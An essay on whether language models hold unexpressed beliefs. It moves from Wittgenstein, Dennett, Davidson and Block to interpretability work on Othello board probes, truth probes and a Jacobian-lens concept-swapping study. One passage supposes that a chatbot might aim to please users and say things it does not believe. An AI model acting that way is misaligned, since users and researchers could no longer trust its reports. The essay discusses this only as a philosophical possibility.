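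Law thinks the argument fails on every main reading. He describes a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks, the prisoner wonders whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one. He has no record of its meaning and nobody to ask, but he still uses it correctly if he keeps writing it on days when he sees a rat. People can therefore follow a rule without being able to check that they are following it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that following a rule requires being able to check. It has less force against the encyclopedia's reading, because the prisoner already had the concept of a rat, and rats exist whatever he thinks.

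Law's other objection is more serious. If pointing can give a word meaning only within an existing language, then public language must have started some other way, and a private language might start that way too. Defenders of Wittgenstein can answer that public language grew out of reactions that people share. Most children, for example, look where someone points, whereas cats react more or less at random. A private diarist has no shared reactions to build on. But this answer rules out only one way of starting a private language, and there may be others. Wittgenstein's argument is therefore better seen as a challenge to believers in private meanings to explain what fixes them.

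### The beetle in the box

Wittgenstein makes a related point with a story in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". People can look only into their own boxes, and they all say they know what a beetle is from looking there. The boxes might contain different things, their contents might keep changing, and some might be empty. If the word still has a use in the shared language, it can't be to name the thing in the box, because that thing makes no difference to how people use the word. Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that "pain" gets its meaning by naming an object that each person can inspect only in themselves. He isn't denying that people have pains.

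A secret that its owner could share is different from Wittgenstein's beetle. The diarist Samuel Pepys wrote in a code so that others could not read his diary, but people eventually deciphered it. Law uses this example to show that Wittgenstein's argument, which applies to content that is private in principle, allows people to have thoughts they have not expressed. Anna's "lantern" is a word in a public language that she happens not to have said.

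If a language model's activations contain a code, it is more like Pepys's shorthand diary, which others could decipher, than the diary in Wittgenstein's private language argument, where "S" records a private sensation. Researchers who have the weights can find out which texts produce a pattern and what happens when they change it. Their tools can produce errors, as can deciphering a diary. Wittgenstein's argument would apply only to a claim that the pattern also has a meaning that its causes, effects and use could never reveal.

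Wittgenstein considers a similar case, in which the diarist's blood pressure rises whenever the diarist writes "S". The diarist can then use the sign to tell people that the pressure is rising, without looking at a gauge. Other people can learn this use, so the meaning is public. It no longer matters whether the sensation was "really" the same each time. In the same way, if an activation pattern reliably guides what a model says about lanterns, it can be about lanterns without also having a private resemblance to earlier patterns.

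Wittgenstein also remarks that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. An imagined critic objects that even a pot can see and hear in a fairy tale. Wittgenstein replies that the pot can also talk. Chatbots can talk, but they have no faces and do not flinch, and Wittgenstein does not say in this remark how much resemblance is enough.

### Kripke's reading

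Saul Kripke gave a very different account of the argument in 1982. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a strange function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke's sceptic imagines a function, quus, that matches plus on every sum a person has ever done but differs on some others. The person's past answers therefore don't settle whether they meant plus or quus. A rule they had in mind doesn't settle it either, since the words of the rule could also have strange meanings. The sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean one function and not the other. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts this but holds that people may still say someone means addition if the community accepts that person's use of "plus". A private language is then impossible because there is no community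 to accept or reject what its speaker says.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this as a reading of Wittgenstein, because he says in the next paragraph that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and he would not have needed the diary argument if community agreement were the answer. On its reading, he requires only that a language could be shared, so someone isolated from birth could invent signs and use them correctly. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks that languages like this person's, which are private only by accident, help to show that the diary argument fails.

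If meaning requires a community's acceptance, as one reading holds, a language model's English might mean something because people accept how it uses words, but a code used only inside its network would mean nothing. On the other reading, others need only be able to learn the code, so it might have meaning before anyone deciphers it.

### Belief as the best interpretation

Wittgenstein's argument does not explain what makes it true that someone has a particular belief. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers this by looking at how people predict one another. People can predict what something will do from physics, or from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. They can also treat it as a rational agent, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought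 to want, and then expect it to act accordingly. Dennett claims that a believer is simply a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way, and that it believes a particular thing if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation.

Dennett denies that this view puts belief in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone, including how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Unless they see him as placing an order, they will not understand that he could have placed it in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks this pattern is real whether or not anyone notices it. Nor does the view make everything a believer. Someone could say that a lectern stays put because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world,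 but this would not help them predict its behaviour, since they already knew it would not move.

Interpretationism, as philosophers call this kind of view, allows for unexpressed beliefs. Anna would say "lantern" if she decided to end the game, would answer "no" if her friend guessed "river", and might smile if someone walked in carrying a lantern. The interpretation on which she has chosen "lantern" predicts all of this, so on this view she has chosen it even if she never tells anyone. She would not have chosen a word if the supposed choice made no difference to what she would do in any circumstances.

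Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, the best interpretation may not settle what they believe, and there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He would presumably say the same about many chatbot secrets. If reruns of the lantern game produce different words, no single choice explains the pattern, so on this view the chatbot has not chosen a word. If it nearly always says "lantern", it may have chosen that word or just have a habit of saying it when asked for a word. To tell these apart, an interpreter would want to know whether the chatbot also answers questions about its secret word as if the word were "lantern".

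A standard objection to behaviourism, which Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, is that a desire cannot be defined by the behaviour it leads to, because that behaviour also depends on the person's beliefs and other desires. Someone who wants an ice cream, for example, will take one only if they know what it is and do not mind owing a favour in return. Dennett avoids this objection because he attributes beliefs and desires together, as parts of one interpretation. A harder case for him comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined people so disciplined that they feel pain but never show it. Someone might hide a belief just as thoroughly.

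Block distinguishes dispositions from capacities. A person who completely hides a belief has no disposition to reveal it but still has the capacity, since they would reveal it if they wanted to. Interpretationists can therefore accept completely hidden beliefs if they count what a person would do with different motives. They then have to say which hypothetical changes they allow. Engineers can alter a network's activations directly, and if whatever the network does after any such alteration counts as its possible behaviour, interpretationism becomes much less distinct from views on which beliefs are to be found inside the system.

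Dennett also warns against assuming that beliefs are like sentences stored in the head. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans, is asked how many, and has to name a number without having had one in mind. Putting a belief or desire into words can make it more precise. If Dennett is right, a precise statement is poor evidence that a person or chatbot had an equally precise thought beforehand.

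Dennett does not rule out internal representations. He gives the example of a simple thermostat, whose state is about room temperature only because of what the device is connected to. The same device could regulate the water in a tank. If engineers gave it a camera, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would make it harder to use as a controller for anything else, and its states would have more specific content. Dennett thinks a system that behaves as flexibly as a person must have a complicated interior, and he expects some version of the theory that people think in an inner language to prove right. But he counts an internal feature as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of the whole system.

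### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson asks how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and what is happening at the time. These observations don't settle what the sentences mean, because whether people accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. If a man says the same sentence whenever it rains, it could mean that it is raining. It could also mean that the sun is shining, if he is always wrong about the weather. The interpreter therefore starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and then looks for a theory of when each of their sentences is true.

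Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* contrasts his approach with Locke's, since Davidson does not explain each word's meaning by an idea in the speaker's mind. The interpreter's assumption that speakers are mostly right is more than a convenience, because Davidson thinks that people can be mistaken about something only if they are right about a great deal else.

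Davidson's interpreter needs to know what in the world prompts the speaker's sentences, so his version of the view is less favorable to machines than Dennett's. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson concludes that only creatures in communication with others can think. He also objected to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In his view, typed answers do not show what, if anything, the machine's words are about. An interpreter would have to see how the machine responds to things they can both observe, and the machine would need a history of dealing with people and objects. A chatbot that correctly names a lantern in a photograph gives such an interpreter more evidence than one that handles only text, but it is unclear whether training on people's texts and pictures counts as the history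 Davidson requires.

### An argument from what chatbots do

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with what they regard as simple observations. If a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and the user points out that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and corrects its answer.

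Cappelen and Dever argue from these observations that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. On their view, anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs about it. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions involve goals. If this is right, ChatGPT would have many beliefs it has not expressed, since it presumably believed that Paris is the capital of France before anyone asked.

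This resembles interpretationism, but Cappelen and Dever do not say that belief consists in being interpretable. They take no position on whether these connections belong to the nature of mental states, and need only the weaker claim that the inferences are reasonable. An observed action is good evidence of an intention, and it would take strong evidence to show that there was none. They compare this with how people learn about one another's minds without examining brains. They also point out that it is a fallacy to infer "ChatGPT is just an autocomplete system" from "ChatGPT is an autocomplete system", as it would be to infer that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player from the fact that he is one.

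Critics are likely to reject the starting point. Someone who is certain that chatbots have no intentions can conclude from this that they do not really answer questions. People can also attribute understanding to a program that has none. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program had only about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. But it rarely fooled anyone who set out to test it, and today's chatbots cope with far more searching conversations. Cappelen and Dever's observations are therefore much better evidence than the secretary's impression, but they can still be mistaken.

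In what they call the most speculative part of their book, Cappelen and Dever consider whether systems like ChatGPT might also have "alien" content, radically different from anything people think. They ask how people could communicate with a system that has such content, and what it would mean for attempts to explain AI decisions. Tests designed for people might not detect it. As an analogy, they imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because humans cannot remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

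Alien content is awkward for interpretationists, because interpreters have to describe beliefs in their own terms. If no human concepts fitted some of a model's states, the best human interpretation would leave part of its behaviour unexplained. Dennett could say that people were missing a real pattern, as his Martians do. Davidson would find this harder to say, since he ties thought closely to communication. Alien content would be hard to express in English, but unlike the diarist's "S", it need not be private in principle, because another model might share it and people might learn the concepts they lacked.

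### The lookup-table machine

Block designed an imaginary machine to show that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this for each new sentence, using only conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but according to Block, it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

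Block's machine is a problem for interpretationists because treating it as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies very well. It would seem to remember her childhood and want to get back to her garden. Yet it only looks up sentences, and none of its processing has anything to do with gardens. Block objects that this processing is far too simple, not merely that it differs from that of people. He thinks Martians with quite unfamiliar mental processes could be intelligent.

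One reply is that nobody could build it. Block works through some figures himself. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation contains a hundred sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), argues that no machine that had only memorised its answers could pass a Turing test. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair answer to anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour alone. But if such machines cannot exist, behaviour may still be excellent evidence of what is going on inside.

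Block reports that Dennett replied by adding the condition that the system must produce its sensible answers without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block says this gives up the original view, since it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but people might not meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether. Block seems right that Dennett has made a concession, though it is a small one for someone who already held that flexible behaviour requires a complicated interior.

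Followers of Davidson can object that the machine's words have no connection with the things they seem to be about. For example, its remarks about the weather would be the same whatever the weather was. Block answers by extending the example to a robot. If the robot's senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of inputs, and the robot would then react to rain as a person does. Davidsonians could still say that the robot lacks the right history, but then its present and possible behaviour would no longer determine what it thinks. An interpretationist could also consistently accept that the machine has beliefs, but would then have to attribute Aunt Bertha's memories to a system that only looks up its next line.

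Language models are not machines of this kind, because even a trillion weights would be far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A model that replies sensibly to a huge range of new questions must work out most of its replies in some way that needs less storage, though it could still have memorised particular answers. If a chatbot explains a well-known puzzle perfectly, its reply alone may not show whether it solved the puzzle or reproduced a solution from its training text. An interpreter could change the puzzle and see whether the chatbot still gets it right, or researchers could examine how the network produced the answer. Cappelen and Dever think that the philosophical questions about ChatGPT do not depend on details of its inner workings. Block's example suggests that some of those details do matter, because learning that a system had looked up its answers would be a good reason to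 stop crediting it with the thoughts those answers express.

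## The view that internal representations are held content

Block's machine is a reason to look inside a system before crediting it with thoughts. Representational realists go further and hold that thoughts are internal states that stand for things and play a certain role in what the system does. On this view, Anna has chosen "lantern" if a state of her brain represents that word and guides her answers. Her friend's interpretation of her behaviour is only evidence about that state. The philosophers Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea defend versions of the view. They differ over what makes a state represent one thing and not another, but none of them holds that content comes from consciousness, so a machine could in principle have states with content.

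### Information and function

Dretske starts from the way smoke carries information about fire. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he held that, given suitable background conditions, a state S carries the information that p if and only if S makes p certain:

P(p | S) = 1

Other philosophers require only that S make p more likely. On either definition, too many things carry information for that to be enough for representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the examples of tree trunks and ringing telephones, which carry information about their causes but do not represent them. If carrying information were enough, representations could also never be mistaken. Millière and Buckner describe a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly is nearby, and occasionally when a bee is. If the state represents whatever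 causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong.

Suppose that horses usually trigger a state in someone's brain, but cows sometimes trigger it on dark nights. Fodor held that the state represents horses if cows trigger it only because horses do, while horses would trigger it even if cows did not. On his account, when a cow triggers the state, it mistakenly represents the cow as a horse.

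Dretske and Millikan hold that what a state represents depends on what it is for. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, explains Dretske's version with the example of a creature that has an internal state that tends to occur when fruit is hanging overhead. At first the state may do nothing. But if the creature gets to eat when the state makes it raise its arm, learning will strengthen the connection between the state and the movement because the state indicates fruit. Indicating fruit is then the state's job, and Dretske says that the state represents fruit. If a shadow triggers it later, the state is wrong, because it has failed to do its job. In Millikan's version, what a state represents depends on what the mechanism behind it evolved by natural selection to do.

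Shea's account also covers representations that work like maps. A set of internal states can represent a domain if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in the domain. Such mirroring can easily arise by chance, so Shea requires the system to exploit it, meaning that the system's success at some task depends on the mirroring.

The metal strip in a thermostat represents temperature because an engineer designed it to. Grzankowski thinks a neural network could be more like the fruit-eating creature, since training can recruit an internal state without any engineer choosing it. Goldstein and Levinstein also think training is enough like natural selection to give states functions. Changes to the weights persist if they reduce the network's errors, much as traits persist if they help animals reproduce. Mutations are random, unlike the adjustments made in training,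 but this difference does not seem to affect what a state is for.

### Three conditions

These theories suggest a working test for representation, and researchers can check each part of it in a network:

1. The state carries information about some fact. Researchers measure how accurately a probe predicts the fact in new cases.
2. Later processing uses the state as information about that fact. Researchers change the state and see whether behaviour changes in the way that its supposed content predicts.
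3. The state can be wrong. Researchers take cases where the network makes a mistake and check whether the state had the wrong value at the time. If it did, they correct it and see whether the mistake disappears.

Millière and Buckner illustrate the test with grammatical number. A sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets" needs a singular verb, but a model might continue it with "are". If a probe read "plural" from the activations that normally carry the subject's number, and changing them to "singular" made the model write "is", that would be good evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject as plural. They add that the experiment alone cannot supply the standard of correctness. Without a theory, such as Dretske's, of what the state is supposed to indicate, the experiment shows only that one value of the state leads to "are" and another to "is".

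The second condition requires that the system use its internal state as information about the right fact, and an observer can easily mistake which fact that is. Grzankowski discusses a study of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that says John and Mary went shopping and breaks off just before naming the person John hands a bottle of milk, the model correctly adds "Mary". A person might rely on knowing that people seldom give things to themselves. The researchers found that the network instead picks out the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Someone who saw only its answer might have credited it with a thought about giving, when it was using information about repeated words.

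### A network that learned Othello

The classic example of the test comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and nobody gave the network the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It could not have done this by memorising games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from training every game that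 began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer of computation were wrong 1.7% of the time at the network layer where they did best, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of the time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing something call out legal moves in your game, and then finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that whatever was calling out the moves was keeping track of the game.

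Probe results alone would not justify that conclusion. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it, even if the network never did. To test whether the network used the board representation, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then ran the rest of the network's computation. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is especially good evidence of use, because the network could not have learned its responses to those boards from any game in its training.

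The probes' extra layer remained a concern, since it could have been doing some of the work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this concern by asking a different question. They trained linear probes to say whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and reached 99.6% accuracy. The earlier linear probes had done badly because they looked for black and white, and the network encodes "mine" and "yours", which swap colours every turn. Editing also became much simpler. At each layer, the researchers replaced the activations x with

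x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit. This gave 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

Later research has confirmed the central finding and made it more precise. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a floor, which is how much of the board someone could predict from where players had placed discs, without working out any captures. The linear probe for black and white falls below the floor, so its accuracy of about 75% is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" is right 99% of the time and closes 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5,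 and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks that had learned more than one version of the rules. Edits based on a probe for the classic game worked nearly as well on another version's boards as edits based on that version's own probe.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This complicates the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network takes shortcuts at this stage, because most of the squares are full and any empty one is increasingly likely to be a legal move. The board still matters late in the game, since editing it changes the predictions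 as expected.

Other researchers have concluded that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. This counts against the idea that the network has discovered one neat procedure for playing Othello, but not against the idea that it has an internal board. Some of the rules use that board. One changes the owner of discs on it when they are captured, and others map positions on it to moves.

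A more serious limitation is that probes can find a board in a network trained on games between strong players even if the network does not treat identical positions consistently. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games, most or all of them between strong human players, and probes could read the board from it with about 90% accuracy. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes later tests of a network trained on championship games. This network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

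The Othello network clearly meets the first two conditions, at least when it has learned from random games. The evidence on error is less complete. Editing the internal board to make it false leads the network to predict moves that would be legal if that board were true, but this does not show that the network's own mistakes come from a false board. To test that, researchers would have to look for a wrong square on the internal board when the network makes one of its rare illegal predictions, and see whether correcting the square made the prediction legal. Cao and colleagues have taken a step towards this by finding that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by the 58th move, and that probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones. They leave for future work whether changing the activations can cause each kind of violation.

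### From representation to belief

A network that accurately represents an Othello board might still have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent a great deal about the world beyond games. They cite research where probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text. They also describe an experiment in which GPT-3 was given numerical codes for shades of red and could then work out which codes stood for shades of blue. Neither result is as strong as the Othello one, because the first shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and the second tests only behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein base their case on many such results together, including some from interventions on larger models.

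They are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which normally work together to produce action. They think instability is perhaps the most serious problem for the idea that chatbots have them, because slightly rewording a question can lead to very different behaviour. If an internal state guides the answer to one version of a question but not to another, it is doubtful that the state is a belief.

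They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a chatbot playing chess today need not care about the poetry it was writing yesterday. A chatbot could then hold content, but only for as long as the conversation lasts. The second is that the chatbot has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. This could be true, but it would be hard to refute if its defenders could explain away every inconsistent answer as a lie. They would need independent evidence of what the chatbot believed, which would probably have to come from its activations.

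AI agents that write software make a better case for beliefs and desires. They can break a task into steps, test their code and change the plan when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by their goals and their beliefs about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations. The agents get their goals from users, start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and may have a patchwork of competing tendencies from different stages of training. Getting goals from users is a weak reason for doubt, since employees also get many of their goals from other people. The patchwork is a stronger reason, because there may be no single set of goals for the agent's beliefs to serve. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do have internal representations, but that it is an open question whether their dispositions to act are robust enough for beliefs and desires.

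Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. As Millière and Buckner report, they propose four standards:

- Accuracy: the state tends to track the truth.
- Coherence: it respects logical relations, so that if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is geography, medicine or anything else.
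- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

In an experiment on coherence, Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of training probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably learned to recognise something that usually goes with truth, such as being the kind of simple positive sentence that appears on Wikipedia. This shows that those probes had not found the model's beliefs, but the model may still have beliefs, and a better probe might pass the test. The Othello network does well on accuracy and use, but it deals with only one subject, so it can hardly test uniformity.

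### Is the content determinate?

Training rewards the Othello network only for predicting the next move, so a critic can say that prediction is the only job its states have. The list of moves determines the whole board, so whenever one of the player's own discs is on a certain square, the moves so far form a certain complicated pattern. Training would have gone exactly the same way whether one of these states represented the disc or the pattern. The critic concludes that there is no fact about which of them it represents.

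Realists can reply that the same argument would apply to animals. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, yet biologists say that the function of the frog's brain state is to detect prey, because that is how it helps the frog survive. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. A model predicting the next word of a physics textbook would do better if it represented some facts about physics. We therefore cannot determine what each internal state contributes just from what training rewards.

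Experiments can also rule out some of the candidates. Nanda and colleagues' results favour the view that the Othello network represents squares as "mine" or "yours", rather than as black or white, which had been a reasonable guess. Grzankowski compares this to research on toads, in which biologists used increasingly specific experiments to find out whether a toad's brain represents flies, small moving shadows or something else. He accepts that the question is not fully settled for Othello. Since the network has never had contact with a physical board, it may represent an abstract one. The difference between the two boards matters little in a game that people can play by calling out squares, but the difference between lanterns and sentences about lanterns is much greater.

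Millière and Buckner think that training a model to predict text does not seem suited to giving its states the function of representing things outside language. They cite a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can do so, because it favours states that help the model give factually accurate answers. But human raters can reward only answers they believe are accurate. If they share a false belief about lanterns, training will favour a state that matches that belief. The state's function might then be to track what people think about lanterns rather than facts about lanterns. Researchers could test for this with questions on which the evidence in a model's training text supports one answer and popular opinion favours another.

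No finite set of experiments will rule out every alternative interpretation of a state, and some philosophers take this as a reason to think that only consciousness can make content determinate. Realists do not have to claim that content is so precise. A state could definitely be about lanterns rather than rivers even if nothing settled whether it was about lanterns or things that people call lanterns. That much precision would be enough for a model to have unexpressed content.

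### Whose representation is it?

Even a state with determinate content might belong to only part of a system. Cognitive scientists say people have many representations that are not among their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "subpersonal" and gives examples such as the "primal sketches" in David Marr's theory of vision. If Marr was right, Anna's visual system produces such sketches whenever she looks at a lantern, but she has no opinion about what is in them. A state inside a chatbot could meet all three conditions and still, like Anna's sketches, belong to only part of the system.

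The Othello network avoids the problem only because it is so simple. It only predicts moves, and its internal board guides most of those predictions, so little else in the network could lack access to the board. A chatbot does many things, and one of its internal states may affect only a few of them. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards offer limited help here. Uniformity concerns whether researchers can read a state the same way across topics, and a model could meet the standard of use by relying on the state for a single narrow purpose.

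Another test would be how widely the model can use the state. Suppose researchers find a state for "lantern" during the guessing game. If it only makes the word "lantern" slightly more likely to come next, it resembles a primal sketch. If it also leads the chatbot to say that the object gives light and to choose "L" when the user asks for the first letter, it is much more like Anna's choice. There may be no exact point where a representation starts to belong to the whole system. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that some of their conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to a small extent.

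## Concepts that models use without writing them

To finish the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", most people think of a spider and then recall how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. Language models also finish the sentence correctly, but they may do so without any step involving spiders. If webs and eight legs often occur together in the training text, a model could go straight from one to the other. The views described so far lead to different predictions about whether the model takes the intermediate step, and researchers can test these predictions.

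The Othello experiments used a small network that only predicted moves. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published comparable experiments on large commercial chatbots in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They looked for internal states that make a model more likely to mention a concept later, whether or not it ever does, and then changed those states to see what else depends on them.

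### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a method that works on the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. A slight change to this vector at one layer and one position in a text passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final vector at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix is a grid of numbers that records how much each number in a final vector changes for a tiny change in each number of the earlier vector.

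In a single text, these effects mix two things together. A state for "spider" makes a model generally more likely to mention spiders, but in the sentence about webs it may also make "8" more likely. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged the matrices over a thousand texts and over the positions within them:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one, and E stands for the average. This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by the matrix and treat the result as if it were the model's final vector:

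lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to score every vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the entries by score gives a list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list for the sentence about webs includes "spider".

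Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains there that the lens estimates what a model would become more likely to say if it thought about a concept very slightly more. Such a small change does not trigger the further steps the concept would normally lead to, so the lens's list tends to show what is in the activation now rather than what the model will later infer from it.

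An older method, the logit lens, skips the averaged matrix and applies W_U directly. This works well in the last layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones, where the vectors are not yet in a form that W_U can decode. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer by an outside writer, compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. After the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shows words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

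The lens also assigns each vocabulary entry a direction in the activations at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. There are more entries than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could produce almost any activation. In practice, only a few are strongly active at once. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set nearest to it, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. The same units also carry the rest of the activation, so the J-space is not a separate region of the network.

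The listed words are labels that help researchers interpret the activation. The model has not sampled any of them, so any content they identify is unexpressed until one of them appears in the model's text.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses a concept on the list, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. If v_s and v_t are the J-lens vectors for two words and V is the matrix that has them as its columns, they compute

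c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ measures how much of each vector the activation h contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of h does not change.

In the simplest test, Sonnet 4.5 has to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answers, "Soccer" is prominent on the list, and it answers "Soccer". When the researchers swap "Soccer" with "Rugby", it answers "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this with altering a scoreboard, which wouldn't affect the game. The test resembles the lantern game, but some state must already favour the next word when the model is about to answer, so the result doesn't show that it had chosen soccer any earlier.

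The spider test is more informative because the model never outputs "spider". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on fifty questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models may have used shortcuts on some of the remaining questions, or represented the intermediate concept in a form that the lens does not capture.

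The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. If the concept swap worked because the vector for "spider" already contains a little of the vector for "8", both swaps would take effect at the same depth.

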